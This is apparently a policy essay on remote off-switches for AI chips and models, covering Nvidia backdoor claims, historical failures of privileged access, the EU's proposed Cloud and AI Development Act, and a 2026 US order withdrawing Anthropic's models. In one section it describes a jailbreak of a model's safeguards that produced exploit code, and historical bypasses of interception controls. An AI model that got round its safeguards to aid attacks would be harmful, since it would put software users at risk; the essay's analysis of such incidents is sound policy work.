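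Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before American export controls shut it out, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Nvidia had therefore lost much of its Chinese business before the summons, and Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chip makers. Several big Chinese internet companies still obtained about 10,000 H200s each when they were allowed to. The episode is better evidence that a government with other reasons to reject foreign chips will use suspicion to justify doing so than that suspicion alone drives customers away, for which it is weak evidence. A real switch would give such a government a much stronger case.

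### Why buyers can't check a denial

The regulator demanded that Nvidia prove its chips had no backdoors, according to heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*. That is nearly impossible, because a tester can show that a chip responds to a known command but can't rule out a response to some unknown one. If the trigger were a secret 128-bit number, trying every possibility at a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years.

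Physical inspection has limits too. The H20 belongs to a family of chips with about 80 billion transistors. A laboratory could grind a chip away layer by layer and look for extra circuits, but this would destroy the sample and reveal nothing about the next batch. It would also miss a switch in the firmware, and a later update could add one.

Some switches would be much easier to detect than others. A chip that needs regular permission to run, for example, stops working when its owner disconnects it from the network for long enough. Readers who commented on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) made this point. They also asked how a stop command would reach an AI chip, which relies on other parts of the computer for its network connection. The command would probably have to pass through software that a careful buyer could monitor. An army could keep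 the computer off outside networks permanently, but a cloud company could not, because its customers have to connect.

Nvidia could let foreign inspectors study its designs and firmware, but that would expose its most valuable secrets to governments that favour its competitors. The inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips they received matched the designs. A buyer who can't rule out a switch is in the same position as the commander who can't be sure a supplier will keep a model running. Even if no switch exists, the buyer has to pay for spare equipment or accept the risk.

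### How privileged access has failed before

No kill switch for AI chips is in general use, so nobody has stolen one yet. The closest evidence comes from other systems that gave an outsider special access, starting with the one Reber cites.

The American government introduced the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key. Each call carried a short block of data from which the government could recover the call's encryption key, and the receiving chip decrypted the call only if the block passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A prototype took about 42 minutes on average to find one. By sending such a block, a user could keep the strong encryption while denying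 investigators the key.

This flaw let users escape the control, but it did not let criminals listen to other people's calls. The equivalent flaw in an off-switch would let a chip keep running after an order to stop, but it would not enable the hostile shutdown that Reber fears. A modern chip control could easily avoid this mistake by using a digital signature hundreds of bits long, which nobody can guess. Like Clipper, though, it would still have to withstand an owner who has the device in hand and plenty of time to defeat it. Clipper also used a secret encryption method, so few outsiders could look for mistakes before the government committed to it. The public showed little interest in buying Clipper phones, and the government eventually gave up.

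A case in Greece is closer to Reber's warning. In 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. The network's exchanges, made by Ericsson, contained functions for lawful wiretapping. Vodafone had not bought the program for managing those functions, which would have helped it keep track of taps. The intruders planted their own software, activated the dormant functions and hid their activity. Ericsson found the software only after it interfered with text messages.

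A remote disable would share this weakness if it lay unused in every chip and someone found a way into the firmware. Owners who didn't know about the function would not be watching it. A wiretap can go unnoticed for months, but owners notice a shutdown immediately. A thief could probably use a stolen off-switch effectively only once before owners and the chip maker responded, and so might save it for a war.

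In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telephone companies. The hackers stole call records, intercepted some people's communications and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. They got into the networks partly through ordinary security flaws, though critics often describe the incident as a break-in through the wiretapping system. The incident suggests that a system with special access attracts skilled attackers who have already found another way in.

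Whoever issued licences for AI chips would attract the same attackers. Even if the issuer kept its signing key in a sealed device that never reveals it, an intruder who took over the computers that send requests to that device might be able to make it sign a false message. The issuer would also have a list of who owned which chips, which would be worth stealing even if the thief could not stop any of them.

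An accident can do as much damage as an attack. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to software with deep access to Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many organisations had to repair their machines one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages. A staged release would have exposed the fault while it affected far fewer customers.

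A chip control would share this weakness to the extent that one mistake could reach every chip at once. If owners held 90-day licences with staggered expiry dates and always renewed at the last moment, a 78-minute outage at the issuer would stop about 0.06% of the chips. With one-minute licences, the same outage would stop all of them. But longer licences would not help if the issuer sent out faulty firmware that crashed the chips.

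### The defenders' reply

Supporters of chip controls can fairly object that critics cite only the failures. Many telephone networks have had wiretapping functions for decades, and nobody can estimate from a handful of scandals how likely another is. They also point out that chips without a kill switch are already vulnerable. An AI chip checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature, so a thief with the signing key could write firmware that stops the chip. In 2022 hackers stole two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign its Windows software, and criminals used them to disguise malware. Those certificates did not control the firmware in AI chips, but the theft shows that Nvidia's signing credentials can be stolen.

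A licence would still add to the risk. The owner of a data centre can test new firmware on a few machines, or refuse it and keep the machines running without it. But chips that need licences will eventually stop working if the owner refuses to deal with the issuer. Anyone proposing a switch should therefore have to show how much it would add to the existing risk from firmware keys, rather than use that risk to justify the switch.

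Openness addresses more of Reber's objections. He attacks secret backdoors, but a chip maker could publish a control's design and keep only the signing key secret, as banks do with the encryption that protects online payments. The chip could show its owner when its licence expires and log every command it receives. Such a log might have exposed the wiretaps in Greece much sooner. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar argument for location checks. It says they can run as visible software that the owner controls and that cannot read the chip's work, and contrasts them with Clipper, which required new hardware and was meant to let the government read private messages.

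The Action Fund is defending location checks, though, and says it opposes kill switches too. Its point about the owner's control can't apply to a remote switch, because a smuggler who controlled the switch would never use it. Openness about the switch would let honest owners know what they were buying and prepare for a shutdown, but whoever held the switch could still disable their chips.

The remaining reply is that critics should compare the risks of a switch with the harm of having no control. Huang has acknowledged the smuggling, and his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), adds that no company could stop it alone. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000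 to a million chips. The estimate relies partly on private data and on trade figures that also include ordinary servers. McGuire complains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Huang could not or would not say how many chips China had received.

The lack of control also hurts honest buyers. On 16 November the American government began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. A Malaysian cloud company waiting for those servers was cut off even though nobody had switched off a chip.

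That is a strong argument for some kind of control, but location checks could deal with much of the smuggling. A remote switch is easier to justify for stopping a dangerous AI system on private servers, but someone planning an attack could look for older chips without one, while a hospital replacing its equipment would get the switch whether it wanted it or not.

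## The case against dependence on a foreign off-switch

A hospital in Rotterdam could agree that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous AI system and still object to giving the American government that power. The hospital has no vote in American elections, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give it no right to appeal. It could object both to what the American government might do and to having to depend on that government's goodwill. In June 2026 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, based a legislative proposal on this objection.

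### Harm without a cutoff

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives the classic account of why such dependence is bad in itself. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave whose kind master leaves him alone is still not free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave has to stay on his good side. Pettit therefore rejects the common view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. He calls the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to a power to interfere in one's choices that one cannot control.

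Depending on another party's off-switch is a form of domination only if the dependent party lacks control over how it is used. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, to be returned only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over at midnight, that is interference but not domination, because the drinker set the terms. By the same reasoning, a hospital that helped to write the conditions for a shutdown, and could enforce them in court, would not be dominated. The hospital in Rotterdam has no such control, so it is dominated even if whoever holds the switch treats it well.

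This complaint doesn't depend on how likely a cutoff is. Good evidence that Washington will almost never cut off an ally would reassure someone worried about losing service, but it wouldn't answer Pettit's objection, because the hospital would still have no control over the decision.

Defenders of the older view of freedom, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is, including the interference that would follow if the weaker party stopped being deferential. They have a point, since almost anyone could harm a neighbour and we don't usually call neighbours masters. But much of the European complaint is compatible with their view, because a threat can change what people do even if no one carries it out.

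Suppose a government wants to fine an American company. It values the fine at 10 units and would lose 100 if its American cloud services were cut off. It will drop the fine if it thinks the chance of provoking a cutoff is above 10%. This can happen without any threat from Washington. Because no cutoff occurs, counting cutoffs would make the power to impose them look harmless. If a fallback reduced the loss to 25, the government would drop the fine only if it thought the chance was above 40%.

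Chavez describes a real case from banking. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The measure would have cut off MBaer's access to dollars. The day after the proposal, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. It might have lost the appeal anyway, but it gave up while the measure was still only a proposal, and the Treasury never finalised it.

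There is less evidence that the threat has intimidated European governments. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) lists EU fines of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €120 million for X. The EU imposed all three while relying heavily on American cloud companies, which shows that dependence hasn't made Europe obedient. The threat may still have had some effect, because outsiders can't count the fines that officials considered and dropped.

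### How a network produces a chokepoint

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how one state gains this kind of power over others. Economic networks tend to develop hubs because new users gain most from joining the service that everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). These correspond to Chavez's "long arm" and "kill switch".

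One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under EU rules, after pressure from the United States. So Europeans, who worry about chokepoints being used against them, have also helped to use one against Iran.

Cloud computing is now concentrated in a few very large hubs. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies, which Propp identifies as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google, have more than 70% of the market.

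Each customer may have had good reasons for its choice. A hospital that picks the best American service slightly increases Washington's leverage over all of Europe, but it bears very little of the added risk itself, so it has little reason to consider it. This is the best argument for legislating rather than letting each hospital decide how independent to be.

### The four assurance levels

The Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, covering chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. Henna Virkkunen said at the launch that nobody should have a kill switch over Europe's critical systems. France had pressed for such measures for more than five years, while Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark resisted. Propp attributes much of the change of mood to President Trump's ambition to acquire Greenland and to American sanctions on International Criminal Court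 officials.

The Cloud and AI Development Act, the centrepiece of the package, warns that foreign decisions could disrupt services and that control over cloud companies could bring "undue economic or political influence". It lists coercion through embargoes or sanctions among the risks.

The Act would sort the cloud services that public bodies buy into four levels. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, notes that these services include AI systems that someone else hosts and runs remotely, so the Act would cover a chatbot that a ministry uses over the internet. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, and Propp gives the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would fall under each level.

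| | Ownership and control | Staff | Software supply chain | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Company established in the EU, foreign parent allowed | No general rule on location | Checks on subcontractors | About 70% |
| Level 2 | Foreign parent allowed if it cannot disrupt the service, reach the data or impose foreign sanctions | In the EU | List of components, blocks on remote interference, audits of security-relevant foreign code, a plan for replacing foreign software | About 20% |
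| Level 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country | EU citizens | As Level 2 | Under 10% |
| Level 4 | No foreign control | EU citizens | No foreign control over the software's development and maintenance | About 1% |

Providers would assess themselves for Level 1. Independent auditors would check the other levels and review their findings every year.

Level 1 has no rule against a foreign cutoff. It mainly requires the company, its equipment and its customers' data to be in the EU, and Propp thinks the European subsidiaries of American companies already meet most of its conditions. So an American order could still interrupt the services behind most public contracts. The Commission can reply that these aren't the critical services. Wilson Sonsini's examples of Level 1 work include tourism campaigns and event management, but also general administration, which a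 city would need restored fairly quickly.

The drafting matters most at Level 2. An American-owned provider would have to show that neither its parent company nor the American government could disrupt the service. Chavez argues that nobody can guarantee this, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. If so, a strict auditor would have to fail every American-owned service, while a lenient one would accept measures that only delay a cutoff.

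The same rule would restrict a supplier's power to stop its own system. An American developer selling its model at Level 2 through a European subsidiary would have to show that its head office couldn't interrupt the service, which is close to what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. The annexes make no exception for a safety emergency. The developer could perhaps give the off-switch to its European staff, but they would need the authority to refuse an order from headquarters and enough information to judge when to follow one.

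### Who would have to use them

National governments and EU institutions would have a year after the Act entered into force to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order". They would look in sectors such as energy, healthcare, defence and policing, and assign each activity to Level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level. Other public bodies would need at least Level 1. If an activity had to move to a new provider, the move could take up to 12 months.

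A public buyer could depart from these rules if no adequate recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much. Private hospitals, banks and electricity companies could assess their own services in the same way but wouldn't have to, although the Commission could later require assessments and protective measures in critical sectors.

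Some European critics think the Act is too weak. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, concludes that the Act is "more likely to preserve the status quo" than to help public buyers build an open European alternative. Its exceptions make that plausible, since a buyer who wants to stay with an American provider can often argue that nothing else is good enough.

The Act is also some way from becoming law. The European Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as a proposal, with support from several EU organisations and objections mostly from outside. Parliament and the member governments have to agree on a text, and if they did so late in 2027, some public services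 might not finish moving until late 2029.

The Commission has already started to change what it buys. In April it awarded four providers a €180 million contract for sovereign cloud services, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026). The contract covers only the EU's own institutions.

### American parts in a European service

Chavez thinks ownership rules regulate the wrong thing: "The switch follows American inputs." A European company may own its data centres but still fill them with American chips, run American software and sell access to an American model. The American government can restrict the supply of all of these without any power over the company. The annexes support his point, since their criteria don't cover hardware.

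How much this matters depends on the input, though. An export ban doesn't stop chips already delivered or software already installed, so a European provider would first lose future deliveries and updates. (A licensing law like the one Bill Foster plans would change that for chips.) A model on an American developer's servers can disappear at once, as Anthropic's two models did in June, no matter who owns the cloud company that resells it.

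The upper levels deal with at least part of that last problem. A developer that served its model remotely as part of a European company's service would probably count as a subcontractor. Level 4 excludes foreign-controlled subcontractors, and Level 3 does too unless the Commission has approved the country. The European company would then need its own copy of a model, either open-weight or licensed. It could keep running that copy after an American order, but it might not get the next version.

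Even Level 4 might not require a European model. The annexes use an earlier EU law's definition of software as computer code. A model's weights are numbers, and lawyers could argue either way about whether they count as code. If they don't, a service could reach the highest level while depending on an American developer for every future improvement. Parliament could settle this by adding model weights to the annexes.

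Chavez is therefore right that the Act wouldn't make Europe independent, but I would not conclude that changing the owner achieves little.

For the services at the top two levels, it would turn many sudden cutoffs into slow declines. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to replace Claude, and a European ministry that lost its supply of chips and updates would probably have at least that long.

Chavez argues that the power belongs to the American government, so only Washington can limit it. But he concedes that ownership rules are among the few tools Europe can use without American cooperation. A government that can't get a binding promise from Washington may reasonably settle for making a cutoff slower.

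### The price of independence

Chavez warns that Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return and fall behind technologically. France's Health Data Hub, which holds French residents' health data, shows why. According to Propp, France's data protection authority and its courts concluded in 2023 that only Microsoft could run it. France has since decided to move it to a French provider, so European providers may be catching up on that kind of work. The gap looks wider for the most advanced AI. Chavez reports that after the June order, EU officials asked for a way for trusted partners to regain access to the American models.

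Migration is also expensive. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's assessments of its own proposals, asked the Commission to include migration costs in its summary of costs and benefits because they affected the total.

How much a customer should give up to avoid a foreign off-switch depends on why it objects to one. In the earlier invented example, the subject loses an average of 2 units a year to wrongful stops. A hospital worried only about losing service shouldn't accept a European alternative that is worse by more than 2 units a year, even if the alternative removed the risk completely. A customer that would accept a larger loss must also value freedom from threats, or independence itself. European governments could defend accepting a larger loss for these reasons, but they should state them openly, because patients would bear part of the loss if the European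 service were worse at reading scans.

American companies suspect that the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act is really meant to take their business. Peters (2026) makes this charge in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, written for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* observes that the level a provider can reach depends less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country. These criteria are harder to justify in a law about reliability than in one about foreign governments, whose power over a company depends on its structure and home country.

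The Act itself contains better evidence of protectionism. One of its stated objectives is to increase European providers' market share by 2035. To qualify its companies for Level 3, a foreign country must also open its own market and public contracts to European cloud services, a requirement unrelated to whether that country can cut anyone off. Members of the European Parliament want the Act to help Europe's technology industry grow as well as to give Europe more control, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

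Supporters can answer that the two aims are hard to separate, because a customer can't leave an American provider without a good European one to move to. OVHcloud, a French company, estimates that it can reach a competitive size only if governments reserve 15% of Europe's public-sector procurement. Levels 3 and 4 together cover at most about 11% of contracts, so the Act would pass that threshold only if Level 2 also kept American companies out. European providers therefore have a strong interest in strict auditors.

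Europeans also point out that the United States sorts cloud services for its own agencies into security tiers, under a programme called FedRAMP. The comparison only partly supports their case, because foreign companies can qualify for FedRAMP's highest tier.

Chavez proposes a fair test of Europe's motives. If Washington accepted binding limits on cutoffs and American services still couldn't qualify, he says, the levels would be industrial policy. The Act leaves Europe some room to pass that test at Level 3, but the conditions are severe. To be approved, a country must have no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt its service or to enforce sanctions that European law doesn't accept. Read literally, this could exclude Britain and Japan as well as the United States, since they also have sanctions laws. Eurosmart (2026), a European digital security association, wants the levels kept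 strict and each approval reviewed regularly, in case ownership or politics changes. Regular review makes sense, but a country is unlikely to give up much of its sanctions power for an approval that the Commission can withdraw.

A European owner would still have an off-switch. It could drop a customer over a commercial dispute, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, and European governments could order it to cut customers off. Propp notes that EU sanctions have already led an American cloud provider to suspend service to a customer outside the EU. The hospital in Rotterdam would have more control over a European owner, because it could go to European courts and its staff could vote in European elections. Staff at a Nairobi hospital that used the same cloud could not vote in those elections, and the hospital could make the same complaint about Europe that Europeans make about the United States.

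## Whether the danger justified the cutoff: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all its customers. The government lifted the order after 18 days. The episode is the best evidence on whether a government will use an off-switch only against the danger that justifies it, as defenders of off-switches assume. Officials had some reason to worry when they acted, and a pause of a few days would have been defensible. But the order covered far more people than the danger required, and it stayed in force after the evidence for it had weakened.

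### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about Fable's release several times and that officials had not objected.

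Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

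The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the order's arrival at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that 2:30 p.m. deadline, so some later accounts are wrong to treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the order. The order took effect immediately, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

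### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The reference to foreign persons "wherever located" relies on the American "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it to that person's home country. A French engineer at Anthropic's headquarters would therefore have needed a licence to use the models, unless she was a permanent resident.

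The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An account with a billing address in Texas might belong to a firm with staff in Toronto, and giving a foreign user access by mistake could have broken the law. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

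### The partial exemption and the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington, but by 16 June the talks had ended without a deal, according to Herrera and Nolan. Ten days later Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

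| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce's order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Partial exemption | No customers | Approved US organisations, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
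| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public | Approved US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

The final letter had conditions. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government, lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

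Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its models and to reserve computing power for their work. These may well be good safety measures, but Anthropic agreed to them while its best products were offline. The episode therefore also shows how much the holder of an off-switch can gain in negotiations from a cutoff, even one it later reverses.

### Two legal grounds, both new

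Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular company it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

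Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent similar letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Commerce used both powers in a new way. Before June, it had never applied export controls to a model as such, as distinct from the model's source code or weights. The military-intelligence regulation applies to specific countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians.

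It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it.

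The government could reply that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a competitor asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters this well by pointing out that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's replies one.

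*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a more promising theory. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, including some tools for cyberattacks, so a model's answer that helped someone build such a tool might be controlled technology however the user received it. This would support a ban on certain answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, whereas Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

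Commerce had its firmest legal basis for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who work with model weights, because weights are the clearest example of controlled technology. But restricting these employees was also the least useful part of the order. Nobody had accused them of anything, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

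Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion, which employed developers in Canada, argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that no export classification covered AI models hosted in the cloud (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*).

The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She was right that customers received no warning, but "without evidence" goes too far, since officials had Amazon's report.

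As a result, no court has decided whether remote access to a model is an export. American courts can sometimes rule on a dispute that is already over if it is likely to recur and would always end before a court could decide it, but someone has to keep litigating. A small company that has its service back has little reason to pay for that. The government can use the same legal theory next time, and a customer whose business depends on the model may fail before it can test that theory in court.

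### How serious the bypass was

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, who advises the administration, described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known.

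The case for the cutoff depends on whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic tested this and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same attack code. If these findings are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers, who could use another model.

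Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, so its own tests need outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body, tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

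The government had a stronger argument in Fable 5's capabilities than in those particular flaws. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have been among the best hacking tools available, so a gap in them mattered more than the same gap in a weaker model. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of attack, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. An official who heard about a gap from the head of Amazon could reasonably have feared that someone would find a wider one.

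If the risk of unknown gaps was grave enough to justify taking Fable 5 offline for 18 days, it is hard to see why the government let the model return with that risk still present. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The filter closed a gap that had probably helped attackers very little. Nobody could promise that Fable 5 had no other gaps, and closer government testing would find only some of them.

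The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which relied mainly on careful selection of its users. Amazon's researchers had said nothing about those users. Officials had a separate complaint about access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. SK Telecom, which other news reports named as the company, denied any such links. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. If so, officials already had a far narrower remedy that worked.

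### A safety recall or a cutoff aimed at foreigners

On 15 June the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published a short note, *Dependence Day?* (2026). The Council argued that the kill switch was no longer hypothetical and that the order was an unprecedented step towards the "practical normalisation" of cutting foreigners off from services.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks this misreads the government's aim. The government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. He argues that no American law clearly let officials order that at short notice. The main sanctions law requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. No agency can recall AI software the way regulators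 recall a drug. Officials could use export law immediately, but it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners.

Christakis criticises the secrecy and the haste, and doesn't defend the result. He points out that nationality is a poor guide to danger. The order did nothing about an American criminal but denied the models to a French expert protecting a power grid.

He is probably right about the motive. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) also finds it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls to do so.

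But the Council has a good case about what comes next. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were American. A developer with reliable identity checks could have complied with the same letter by cutting off only its foreign customers, and any developer that fears another order now has a reason to build such checks. When the government began to relax the order, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to American organisations. Its foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting on 30 June, so by then access did depend on nationality.

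Some people suspected that the government simply wanted to punish Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklist in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. An administration official said of the company, "They screwed us" (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, so the bypass may have been more an opportunity to issue the order than the reason for it.

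A grudge against Anthropic can't explain the government's treatment of OpenAI. Spencer Fane reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after the government asked it to. But that was a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

### What a better law would fix

The order was arguably necessary for its first few days, while officials found out what Amazon's report meant. By 16 June they had met Anthropic's engineers in person, and they could have run the same test on other companies' models to see whether Fable 5 was unusual. Keeping Mythos 5 offline for another ten days, and Fable 5 for another two weeks, required better evidence than the government has made public. Although no law can make officials weigh evidence well, one could make an emergency order lapse after a few days unless technical experts confirmed the danger.

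The order's worst failing, and the easiest to fix, was that it was too broad. Officials were worried about one kind of misuse of one model and about a few users of another, but they cut off hundreds of millions of people because the law they used distinguishes by nationality instead of risk. A better law would let them restrict a single capability or group of users. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow this, but only after an incident.

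Anthropic had a few hours' warning, which may be all that a real emergency allows. It is more troubling that no published rule set out how Anthropic could have avoided the order. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order on AI security that set up voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", yet ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. A law could specify for developers in advance what would trigger a shutdown.

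Customers had no warning. AI Frontiers expected the short-term harm to Europe to be modest, because governments there had not yet built American models deeply into their services and GPT-5.5 was still available. Both conditions could change, and a law could require more notice for hospitals and other critical users.

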